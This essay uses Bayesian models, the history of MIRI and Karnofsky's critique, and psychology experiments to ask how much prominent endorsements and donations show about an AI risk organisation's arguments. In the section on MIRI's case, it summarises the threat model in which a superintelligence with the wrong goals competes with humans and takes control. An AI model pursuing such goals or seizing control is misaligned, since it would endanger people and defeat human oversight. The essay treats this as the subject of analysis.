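# Are public endorsements from prominent figures good evidence that an AI risk organisation's arguments are sound?

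## Where does the question come from, and what exactly does it ask?

An endorsement publicly lends a person's name to an organisation, a statement or a book. Organisations that warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) collect endorsements, as other charities and campaigns do, and cite scientists, investors and company founders by name. Many of the same people also back these organisations by giving money, serving as board members or advisers, or appearing at events. A backer may agree with all or very little of what the organisation says about AI.

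These organisations' arguments are long and hard to check because they depend on technical claims about machines that nobody has yet built. A reader who cannot judge each step may reasonably look at who finds the arguments convincing. How useful such endorsements are as a guide depends on what the reader takes them to show. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced this difficulty in 2011 and 2012, when he examined a small charity called the Singularity Institute.

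### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. It was still small in February 2011, when its staff told Karnofsky in an interview that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, according to his notes. The investor Peter Thiel provided $250,000 of that income, or roughly a third to a half.

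The money paid for several activities. Some staff worked on theory, especially on how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal. Others tried to publish academic papers or ran a programme for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into books. The institute also held the Singularity Summit, a conference with well-known speakers, which roughly paid for itself. A person could like any one of these activities and have no opinion about the rest.

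The theoretical work rested on an argument that Karnofsky summarised in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique he published in May 2012. According to the argument, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years, by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. This machine will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to maximise that score. Its superior intelligence will let it reshape the world to that end, and humans will be unable to stop it. The outcome therefore depends on what the utility function rewards. Human values are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, so unless its designers take great care, the function will leave those values out and the machine will in effect wipe out humanity. The institute concluded that the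 world needed "Friendliness theory", research on how to give a self-improving AI goals that stay good for humans. It could use the theory to build a safe AGI itself, or give it to whoever was going to build one.

In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that the public would not confuse the two organisations. The following month it announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and would now concentrate on research (MIRI, 2013).

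The present argument descends from the old one. MIRI's *The Problem* sets it out under five headings. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and systems that match humans are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. A superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-directed way, because solving problems over a long time horizon is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal. It is very likely to have the wrong goals, because developers train modern AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, and have no method for giving a system a particular goal or verifying that it has that goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would compete with humans for resources and control, and would win. Under the last heading, MIRI argues that governments must halt progress towards superintelligence through an effective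 worldwide ban. Without an aggressive near-term policy response, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90%.

MIRI has since drafted the ban as a treaty, described in its *Summary* (2026). The United States and China would be the first two parties, and other states would join later. Signatories would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. By one estimate, training runs for about 30 AI models had already exceeded ten times that limit by 2025. Owners of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The draft permits targeted military action, as a last resort, against a facility developing superintelligence.

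The two versions differ considerably. In 2011 the remedy was a research programme that a small team might carry out. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, worked on the technical problem for about a decade before giving up on that route, and he told the Brazilian magazine Exame that the way out is now political (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026). The grounds for the premises have also changed. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute assumed an AGI would pursue goals of its own. MIRI now gives reasons for expecting this, including that the leading AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems that do. Anyone who endorsed the institute's reasoning in 2011 endorsed a case for Friendliness theory, so that endorsement should not be counted as support for the case for a ban.

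### The interview and the critique

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He also said that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

When he interviewed the staff the following February, he also agreed that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future, and that a friendly one, if somebody could create it first, would do astronomical good. He doubted whether the institute's work would help to bring that about. He said his intuitions counted for little because he knew little about AI research, so he looked at what better-placed people did. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments.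 Those he knew personally and thought best able to evaluate the arguments disagreed with them, for much the same reasons as he did. Many impressive people had loose connections with the institute, for instance as speakers at the Summit, "but few explicitly endorse your mission and capability to follow through on it".

The staff answered that the two biggest names were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had looked for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel but not about Tallinn, and he said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. He and Tallinn talked that May, and GiveWell (2011) published a record of the exchange online.

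Karnofsky's view hardened nonetheless. In his May 2012 critique, he called the institute's argument for the value of its own work "both wrong and poorly argued". He also returned to the subject of the institute's supporters, in a passage headed "Lack of impressive endorsements". People had pointed him to Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, as impressive supporters. He had seen no on-record statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views, and from watching them speak at Summits he had the impression that they disagreed. Karnofsky does not mention Tallinn in that passage, but he refers to him as a supporter elsewhere in the critique.

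The passage is in the half of Karnofsky's critique that deals with the institute as an organisation, near a complaint about the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the charity, which had a budget of $541,080. He treated missing endorsements as a reason to doubt the institute's competence. His objections to its argument fill the other half of the critique and do not rely on who supported it.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He and Yudkowsky both published replies that summer.

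MIRI still has prominent supporters and still mentions them. *The Problem* opens with a one-sentence statement on extinction risk and names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, describing them as the three most cited living scientists in AI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanked Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for a gift of $10 million. It did not report what Moskovitz thinks of the case for a ban, so a reader who wants to learn something from the gift is in much the same position as Karnofsky was with Thiel's.

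### Five claims that an endorsement might support

The staff and Karnofsky were partly at cross purposes in 2011, because "supporter" can mean several things. A well-known name beside that of an AI risk organisation might be evidence for any of these claims:

1. AI risk deserves attention.
2. The risk is large.
3. The organisation's staff are capable.
4. The organisation's specific argument is sound.
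5. The remedy it proposes is the right one.

A specific argument is a chain of reasoning particular to the organisation, such as the one from utility functions to Friendliness theory. The general view that AI is risky is much older and more widely held.

Some of these claims follow from others. If MIRI's current argument is sound, and companies keep trying to build superintelligence, then the risk is large and deserves attention. But someone may think the risk is large because of engineered viruses or a war between states racing for AI, and regard MIRI's account of goal-directed machines as a distraction. People also disagree about how large the risk is. Hinton, whom *The Problem* quotes, has given a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Either figure would be alarming in any other field, but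 both are well below the 90% or more that MIRI's leadership expects if governments do not act.

People can also support the remedy without accepting the argument, as MIRI's own researchers have pointed out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of the draft treaty, says that the main reason for a halt is the danger of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and take control. But a halt would also help against mass unemployment, geopolitical upheaval and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who do not worry about misaligned machines may still support it. If a trade unionist signed a call for a ban to protect jobs, the signature would show real support for the remedy but would not be evidence that the argument is sound. Conversely, a person might accept every step of the argument and still think that a worldwide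 ban is unenforceable.

Karnofsky is an example of someone who accepted that AI risk deserves attention but rejected the specific argument. He had said the first in 2010 and confirmed it in January 2012, in a comment under the same blog post. Four months later he published three objections to the argument. One concerned the premise that an AGI will act to maximise a utility function. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a person to use or ignore. Such a "tool" calculates which action would do best by some measure and reports the result, while an "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, that an AGI probably could as well, and that a tool would be far safer. If he was right, the institute's argument fails at an early step, because the danger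 it described comes from a machine that acts on its own calculations.

His other two objections led him to the same verdict. He doubted that there would be a sudden jump to AGI, and he thought Friendliness theory was relevant only if there was one. He also objected to the remedy itself, putting the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the institute built an AGI with a goal it had proved friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He concluded that work on Friendliness theory would most likely make no difference to the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would raise it.

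If the institute had listed Karnofsky in 2012 among the people who take AI risk seriously, the listing would have been accurate, but a reader who inferred that he agreed with the institute's reasoning would have been wrong, because he disagreed with it. The example shows that a thoughtful person can take the risk seriously and still reject the institute's reasoning, as he did publicly for two years. It doesn't depend on whether his objections were good, and his tool argument in particular looks weaker now that companies are working hard to build agents.

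### What "sound" means, and how to measure evidence

Philosophers call a deductive argument sound when its premises are all true and guarantee its conclusion. Arguments about future technology usually aim to show only that an outcome is likely, so a wider definition is more useful. In this sense, an argument is sound if its premises are true and either guarantee the conclusion or support it well.

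An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. Karnofsky thought AGI could be just as catastrophic as the institute feared if people deliberately built agents to gain power ahead of their rivals. But he thought the danger would then come from reckless programmers with no interest in Friendliness theory, and that the appropriate response would be security measures to stop them. So a prominent person who says that AI may well end in disaster endorses something close to the institute's conclusion, but not necessarily its argument for that conclusion.

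Finding each step plausible is also not enough to accept the whole argument. Suppose an argument has five premises, and each has a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Karnofsky made a related complaint when he called the institute's scenario more "conjunctive" than it looked, meaning that many separate things had to go as predicted. MIRI argues instead that many different paths lead to catastrophe, so one failed prediction would not prevent it. The disagreement matters for interpreting endorsements, because a person can find every step of a conjunctive argument plausible and still think it only slightly more likely than not that all the steps are true.

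Few readers will be certain either way about soundness, so an endorsement can at most make them more or less confident. The standard measure of how much is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

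To use it, one states one's prior belief as odds and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks the odds that an argument is sound are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A famous scientist then endorses it. There was a 30% chance that she would do so if the argument was sound and a 10% chance if it was not. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If she was 30% likely to endorse it in either case, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. The same is true of an endorsement from an enthusiast who was 90% likely to give it in either case, however warmly he expresses it.

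The same act can have a different ratio for each of the five claims. A large gift to an AI risk charity might be three times as probable if the cause deserves attention as if it doesn't, but about equally probable whether or not the charity's specific argument is sound. Karnofsky had seen Thiel's and Kurzweil's support and did not take it as agreement with the institute's argument. He wrote that clear, on-record statements from the two men endorsing the institute's arguments and the importance of Friendliness theory would shift his views "somewhat".

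## How much should one endorsement change a reader's mind?

The scientist in the example above had a 30% chance of endorsing a sound argument and a 10% chance of endorsing an unsound one. Such probabilities are hard to guess directly because people endorse arguments for several reasons at once. It is easier to estimate the chance of each kind of reason and then combine the estimates.

### Two routes to an endorsement

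Suppose that a person can come to endorse an organisation's argument in two ways. She may read it, find it convincing and say so publicly, with probability a. Or she may have some other reason that would lead her to endorse it whatever she thought of the reasoning, such as friendship with the staff or a general worry about AI, with probability b. She stays silent only if neither happens. If the two are independent, the chance of silence is (1 − a)(1 − b), so:

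P(endorsement) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Soundness affects a, because a sound argument is more likely than an unsound one to convince a competent reader, but it does not affect b. All values of a and b below are illustrative.

Take a reader who gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound, and an endorser for whom a is 0.4 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is not. Suppose that she is an old friend of the founder, and that b is 0.5. Then:

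P(endorsement | sound) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(endorsement | unsound) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

likelihood ratio = 0.70 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.27

The reader's belief should rise from 20% to 24%. If the endorser is instead a stranger with nothing to gain, and b is 0.05, the two chances become 0.43 and 0.145. Their ratio is about 2.97, so the reader's belief should rise from 20% to 43%.

If 200 of 1,000 arguments are sound, the friend would endorse 140 of the sound ones and 440 of the unsound ones, so 24% of the arguments she endorses are sound. The stranger would endorse only 86 sound ones and 116 unsound ones, so 43% of the arguments she endorses are sound. The two are equally good judges, but the friend gives 378 more endorsements, and 324 of those go to unsound arguments.

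The more other reasons a person has to endorse an argument, the weaker her endorsement is as evidence that the argument is sound. If b were 0, the ratio would be 4 and the reader's belief would rise from 20% to 50%. If b were 1, she would endorse every argument, so the reader's belief should stay at 20%.

Better judgement can make up for only part of this. A flawless judge would be convinced by every sound argument and by no unsound ones. Suppose she endorses every sound argument, but also endorses unsound ones with probability b, even though they don't convince her. Her ratio is then 1 ÷ b. If b is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and her endorsement raises the reader's confidence that the argument is sound from 20% to 33%. No endorser with the same b can raise it further.

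The assumption that b is the same for sound and unsound arguments may be wrong. Capable staff might attract more friends and produce better arguments. If b were 0.55 for a sound argument and 0.45 for an unsound one, the original endorser would take the reader to 27% instead of 24%. The difference could also be in the other direction if dramatic claims attract supporters and are more likely to be mistaken. With b at 0.4 for a sound argument and 0.6 for an unsound one, the ratio is exactly 1, and the endorsement provides no evidence even though the endorser is a fair judge.

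### Partly reliable witnesses

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem, that of a witness who may or may not be reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, studied how far test results from an imperfect instrument can confirm a hypothesis. Their approach also covers human witnesses, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability*. A reliable witness always reports the truth. An unreliable one answers at random, as if by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one. The reader does not know which kind of witness this is. If R is the reader's probability that the witness is reliable, and r is the chance that an unreliable witness says yes, then:

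P(yes | claim true) = R + (1 − R) × r

P(yes | claim false) = (1 − R) × r

Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 20% and that R and r are both 0.5. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3, and raises the probability of the claim to 43%. The reader should also lower R from 50% to 29%. A reliable witness had only a 20% chance of saying "yes" to this claim, while a random one had a 50% chance, so the "yes" is evidence that the witness is random. In this model, trust in the witness falls whenever the claim's prior probability is lower than r.

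Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust him less. If she had thought him highly reliable, she should also become somewhat less sure of her own view. Similarly, a reader who doubts an AI risk organisation's argument and then learns that a respected scientist endorses it may reasonably think a little better of the argument and a little worse of the scientist.

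Bovens and Hartmann's model gives an endorsement more weight than the two-route model does. If the claim is true, the two formulas are the same, with R in place of a and r in place of b. They differ if the claim is false, because a reliable witness never affirms a falsehood, whereas a good judge may still endorse a bad argument for a friend's sake. If R is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the witness model gives a ratio of 2.3 and raises a reader's belief from 20% to 37%. If b is 0.5, and a is 0.4 for a sound argument and zero for an unsound one, the two-route model gives a ratio of 1.4 and raises belief from 20% to only 26%. The witness model may suit a laboratory instrument, but the lower figure is safer for public endorsements.

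A witness can also be worse than random. Erik Olsson's model, which Merdes and colleagues compare with Bovens and Hartmann's, allows for a systematically wrong source whose "yes" is evidence against a claim.

Both models let a reader revise their trust in a witness by checking the witness's statements against what the reader already believes. People do this when they cannot check statements against outcomes. The maker of a pregnancy test can compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant, but nobody can wait to find out whether an argument about human extinction was right. The reader's beliefs may themselves be wrong, however, and after running simulations, Merdes and colleagues concluded that neither model solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from such beliefs. A reader who rates an endorser highly mainly because they already agree with the endorser has therefore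 not found a good estimate of a.

### How people weigh a source in experiments

Psychologists have used similar models to study how ordinary people respond to sources. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treated the source and content of a message as parts of a single likelihood ratio. On this approach, a source the reader only partly trusts can move belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. In their example, the reader starts at 50% and is 60% sure that the source is reliable, and belief levels off short of certainty even when the reported evidence, taken at face value, has a likelihood ratio of about 10 trillion. The limit of 1 ÷ b in the two-route model has a similar cause, since in both cases the reader might have received the same message if the claim were false.

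Their first experiment tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In it, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe because he has read about experiments that found no side effects. Some students read a version with one experiment and others read one with fifty. Dave had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Jimmy should be.

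Both the source's reliability and the amount of evidence affected ratings, and the source had the larger effect. The F statistic, which compares the variation a factor produces with random variation, was 247.7 for the source and 101.7 for the amount of evidence. The two factors also had a smaller interaction, with an F of 7.9. Strong evidence from a reliable source earned higher ratings than the two separate effects added together would give.

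The second experiment happened to include celebrity praise. 120 Cardiff University undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. The strongest message listed ingredients and test results, the middle one relied largely on praise from a leading football team and a tennis player, and the weakest was mainly about the bubbles and the name. Each message came either from an independent consumer watchdog or from the dubious email address.

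The source made a statistically significant difference only for the message with the celebrity praise, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog. Each group had only 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences for the other two messages. Average belief was highest after the strongest message from the watchdog, at 7.6 out of 10. That may be the levelling off that the model predicts, but Hahn and colleagues point out that people also tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale.

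Later work separated expertise, the ability to give good information, from trustworthiness, the intention to give it. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) built both into a model and reported two experiments in which people's ratings were broadly consistent with the model's predictions. *Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) then applied a similar model to endorsements by real politicians.

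In the summer of 2015, Madsen asked 252 American voters online how often different kinds of politician would support good and bad policies. On average, they thought a completely trustworthy expert would support a good policy 80% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time, which makes support about 3.6 times as likely for a good policy. For an untrustworthy expert the figures were 35% and 60%, a ratio of about 0.6. By these estimates, an untrustworthy expert's support is evidence against a policy.

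The participants then read that one of the candidates had publicly supported or attacked an unnamed policy, and rated how likely the policy was to be good. They had no other information about it, and the model used 50% as their assumed starting point. The average rating was 65% after support from Sanders, whom they trusted most, 31% after support from Trump, whom they trusted least, and 64% after an attack by Trump.

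Madsen calculated what each participant should have concluded from their own estimates. These predictions accounted for 82.4% of the variation in the average ratings, but only 46.2% of the variation between individuals when a candidate supported the policy and 31.7% when a candidate attacked it. Some participants probably misunderstood the questions about probabilities. Others seem to have considered factors that the model leaves out. For instance, men and women responded differently to Clinton's verdicts even though they rated her trustworthiness and expertise similarly.

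In a second study, 511 participants received the verdicts of Bush and Sanders one after the other. The model's predictions accounted for 69.0% of the variation in the averages but less than a fifth of the variation between individuals. In three of four comparisons, the order of the verdicts changed the final rating, which would not happen if people followed the model exactly.

In aggregate, people thus weigh endorsements roughly as their own estimates imply. The experiments did not test whether those estimates were correct. Someone who trusts the wrong politician can follow the model perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the policy.

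### Walton's critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton drew up critical questions for appeals to expert opinion that can help a reader estimate a and b for a real endorser. *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) lists them. (*Ad verecundiam* is the traditional name for an appeal to authority.) Each question relates to a part of the two-route model.

| Walton's question | Applied to an endorser | What it tests in the model |
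|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can she tell sound arguments from unsound ones? | The gap between the two values of a |
| Field | Does her skill extend to arguments about AI risk? | The same gap, for this particular argument |
| Opinion | What exactly did she endorse? | Which claim the two values of a refer to |
| Trustworthiness | Would she lend her name without being convinced? | b |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree with her? | The odds before her endorsement |
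| Backup evidence | Does her verdict rest on evidence that she examined? | Whether a has any role at all |

Expertise in one field may be useless in another. An eminent biologist might endorse 40% of sound arguments in biology and 10% of unsound ones, a ratio of 4. If he endorsed 40% of arguments about machine goals whether they were sound or not, the ratio would be 1, and his endorsement of one would not be evidence that it was sound.

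Karnofsky pressed the question of which opinion Thiel and Kurzweil had endorsed. Someone who has endorsed only the importance of AI risk might have been almost as likely to do so if the organisation's argument were unsound.

If the endorser never examined the argument, it cannot have convinced her, so both values of a are zero. She was then equally likely to endorse it whether or not it was sound, so her expertise makes no difference.

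Walton's trustworthiness question is about whether the expert is personally reliable. With endorsements, b covers much more than dishonesty. An honest person can still sign a statement because a friend asked her to or because she likes its general aim.

Agreement among experts is further evidence and has its own likelihood ratios. How much it adds depends on whether the experts reached their verdicts independently, which a later section covers.

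A checklist does not show how much to discount an endorsement when one of the answers is poor. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, recommend combining such lists with Bayesian reasoning. This helps because the answers do not simply add up, as the two-route model shows. A poor answer on trustworthiness limits the ratio to 1 ÷ b, however good the answers on expertise and field are. If the endorser cannot tell sound arguments about AI from unsound ones, the ratio stays at 1 even when every other answer is excellent.

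### Dismissing authority and deferring to it

An endorsement cannot make an argument sound, but it can be evidence that the argument is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the particular case, so it is a mistake to dismiss every endorsement, as some readers do, because logic textbooks have traditionally classed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Hahn and colleagues make the same point about another supposed fallacy, the argument from ignorance. It is fairly reasonable to believe that a drug is safe because 50 studies reported in a medical journal found no side effects, but silly to believe in ghosts because nobody has disproved them. The two arguments have the same form, so the form cannot be what makes the second one bad.

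Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, gives a more serious reason for thinking such arguments weak, which is that experts share many of the biases of novices. He complains that nearly everyone who writes about these arguments assumes that an expert's judgement counts as evidence, but the two-route model does not have to assume this. If Mizrahi is right about some field, the two values of a for its experts are close together. With values of 0.4 and 0.35, an endorsement even from an expert who had no other reason to give it would raise a reader's confidence only from 20% to 22%. But whether the values are that close has to be established for each field and kind of question, so his objection does not justify ignoring endorsements in general.

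Other readers treat a respected person's endorsement as conclusive. Walton warns in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* that expert opinion can overwhelm a person's own deliberation even when the experts are divided. A reader who starts out thinking an argument is 20% likely to be sound would need an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 76 to reach 95%. Even if the endorser were certain to endorse a sound argument, she could have at most about a 1.3% chance of endorsing an unsound one. To justify that figure, a reader would have to rule out almost every reason an intelligent person might endorse a mistaken argument, including haste and loyalty.

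*The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* traces a similar pair of mistakes to a formula by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, which represents each witness's reliability as a single number. Because the formula leaves out the details of the situation in which the witness speaks, it encourages a false choice between extreme scepticism about testimony and too much faith in it. Rating endorsers simply as "credible" or "not credible" creates the same problem, since neither label fits an excellent scientist who readily signs whatever her friends send her. The two-route model at least describes her ability and her readiness to sign separately, although it is still a crude picture of a person's reasons.

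### What if nobody knows the inputs?

Nobody knows a or b for a real person, so the results are no better than the guesses that went into them. In some fields, a reader could instead check a record of which arguments proved sound. *Arguments from Expert Opinion* (2020) counts both statistical inference and Bayesian updating among the correct ways to reconstruct arguments from expert opinion. But nobody has such a record for arguments about superintelligence, so readers have to guess. They can vary their guesses and see which conclusions change.

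The table shows how confident a reader who starts at 20% should be after one endorsement. The numbers in brackets are the values of *a* for a sound and an unsound argument.

| Endorser | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily convinced (0.8, 0.6) | 25% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Fair judge (0.4, 0.1) | 43% | 32% | 24% | 21% |
| Good judge (0.8, 0.1) | 58% | 43% | 29% | 23% |
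| Flawless judge (1, 0) | 83% | 56% | 33% | 24% |

The 43% figure for the stranger depends on the guesses. With b at 0.05, the result varies from 25% to 83% with how good a judge she is. So when someone has few other reasons to give an endorsement, a reader needs to know something about her judgement to learn much from it.

The weakness of the friend's endorsement depends much less on them. When b is 0.5, the reader's belief stays between 22% and 33% for all four endorsers. When b is 0.8, belief hardly moves, and even a flawless judge raises it only to 24%. In every row, the reader's final belief is lower when b is higher.

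The prior is also a guess. A sceptic who starts at 5% should move to 6% after the friend's endorsement or 14% after the stranger's, while a reader who starts at 50% should move to 56% or 75%. The two readers can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the argument is sound.

The limit on the friend's endorsement would hold even if some details of the two-route model were wrong. If she had at least a 50% chance of endorsing an unsound argument, the ratio cannot be more than 2, because her chance of endorsing a sound one cannot be more than 100%. This is true whether or not her reasons are independent of one another, and whether or not b differs between sound and unsound arguments. So a reader who knows little about an endorser can begin by asking how likely she was to endorse the argument even if it were unsound. If that was very likely, the reader does not need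 to work out how good a judge she is.

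## What does backing an organisation show about the backer's view of its arguments?

Backing an organisation, unlike endorsing it, often involves no statement that a reader can interpret. When a wealthy person gives money to an AI risk organisation or joins its board, the reader has to work out what that person probably believes and then ask whether the belief is evidence that the organisation's argument is sound, and each step weakens the inference.

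### How little a donor needs to believe

Suppose a donor values the success of a project at $1 billion, meaning that she would pay up to that much if success were certain. The project needs $250,000 and will not go ahead without her. Let p be its chance of success, V the value she puts on success and c the cost. If she goes by expected value, she should give whenever:

p × V > c

p > $250,000 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 0.025%

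A chance of one in 4,000 is therefore enough. The threshold depends heavily on what success is worth to her:

| Value of success to the donor | Chance of success that justifies $250,000 |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.5% |
| $100 million | 0.25% |
| $1 billion | 0.025% |
| $10 billion | 0.0025% |

A donor who gives the project a 0.03% chance of success and a donor who gives it a 90% chance would both donate. An observer can infer only that the donor's estimate is above the minimum needed to justify donating, and that minimum is very low for anyone who thinks human survival is at stake.

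The minimum chance of success that would justify a gift rises in proportion to the gift's size. If Moskovitz valued MIRI's success at $1 billion, his $10 million gift would need only a chance above 1% to make sense. The minimum also depends on what else the money could do. A donor who could get $10 worth of good per dollar from another charity should require ten times the chance of success, but for the $250,000 gift that is still only 0.25%.

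They are also beliefs about the project rather than the argument behind it. Suppose the project can succeed only if the argument is sound and the staff manage to do what it recommends. If the donor thinks the staff have a 1% chance of managing it, she needs to think the argument is at least 2.5% likely to be sound. If she thinks they have only a 0.1% chance, she needs to think the argument is at least 25% likely to be sound. So a gift from someone with a low opinion of the staff could be evidence of a fair amount of confidence in the argument, but donors rarely publish their opinion of the staff. And if the project could succeed in some way that doesn't depend on the argument, for instance by drawing talented people into the field who then find a better approach, the gift doesn't imply any minimum level of confidence in the argument.

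Some of the Singularity Institute's supporters reasoned much like this donor. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky reported that they commonly told him the institute would be a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than they should be, because its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success was enough. He had met this reasoning before the 2011 interview, where he called it "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment about a stranger who extracts money by promising an astronomical and almost certainly fictitious reward. The institute's staff replied that they rejected it too, though others might use it on their behalf. Supporters who give this reason are saying that their donation does not depend on the institute's arguments being good.

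### What a costly signal can show

Economists call an act a costly signal when it reveals something about a person because other people would not find it worth the cost. A gift of $250,000 is one, because few people who were indifferent to the future of AI would make it. It is decent evidence that the donor cares about something the organisation does, but its size does not show what. Someone who thinks Friendliness theory is a mistake but wants the Singularity Summit to continue could give the same amount as someone who accepts every step of the institute's argument.

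Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Take the fair judge from the last section, whom a sound argument convinces 40% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time, and a reader who starts at 20%. Suppose that she gives with probability 30% if the argument has convinced her, and with probability 10% if it hasn't, because she likes other things about the organisation. Then:

P(gift | sound) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

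P(gift | unsound) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12

The gift has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should raise the reader's probability that the argument is sound from 20% to 27%. It also raises the probability that the argument convinced her from 16% to 36%, so she probably still doesn't agree with it. If she had simply said that the argument convinced her, and the reader could trust her to say so only if it was true, the likelihood ratio would have been 4 and the reader's probability that the argument is sound would have risen to 50%. The statement would be stronger evidence than the gift, even though it costs her no money, because it is directly about whether the argument convinced her.

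A gift can be more informative if it is a painful sacrifice. If it were so large that she would make it 10% of the time when convinced and only 1% of the time otherwise, the ratio would rise to 2.4 and the reader's estimate would reach 38%. This works only if the size of the gift deters people who are unconvinced by the argument. Someone devoted to the cause or to the staff may give a great deal without accepting the argument. And $250,000 is no great sacrifice for a billionaire, since it is at most one four-thousandth of the fortune, the same share as $25 for someone with $100,000.

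People had plenty of reasons to support the Singularity Institute besides agreeing with its arguments. In the part of his critique that *LessWrong* readers discussed under the title *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky suggested that Thiel and Kurzweil might have supported it because of the Summit or to increase general interest in ambitious technology. The Summit was also a chance to socialise. About 100 people from the technology world came to the party at Thiel's San Francisco home that opened the 2007 event.

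Personal attachment may have mattered as well. The staff told Karnofsky that their fellows programme was mostly a way to have interesting people spend a few months with them, and that it had almost paid for itself in donations. Some donors may have given because they heard the arguments at length and found them convincing, and others because they liked the people they had been living with, but the donations would look the same in the accounts either way.

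A donor who likes long shots will also back many projects, expecting most to fail. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) describes Breakout Labs, a programme through which the Thiel Foundation had given money to 19 futuristic start-ups in two years. One of them, Modern Meadow, grew leather and meat from animal cells and received $350,000, more than Thiel gave the institute in the year before the 2011 interview. According to the article, Thiel crafts his gifts "to make a point". The point may be that a neglected kind of work deserves money, and a donor can make it by funding a recipient whose theory he has never examined.

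### How other donors read a famous name

Charities publicise their famous donors because the names bring in money. Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested this with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. The charity wrote to 61,466 people in the United States who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered a match of two dollars for each dollar given. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the match, and the other half said it came from an anonymous donor.

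Over the next three months, 1.06% of the people who saw the Gates name gave something, against 0.84% of the others, a difference of roughly 70 donors in this sample. Average revenue per letter rose 42%, from $0.31 to $0.44. The effect was about five times as large among people who had previously given to poverty charities that the foundation supported. The extra giving continued after the match had ended.

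A second mailing, to previous TechnoServe donors, compared the Gates match with no match. The match raised the share who gave from 0.47% to 0.86%. This supports the view that the Gates name attracted donors in the first experiment, rather than the word "anonymous" putting them off.

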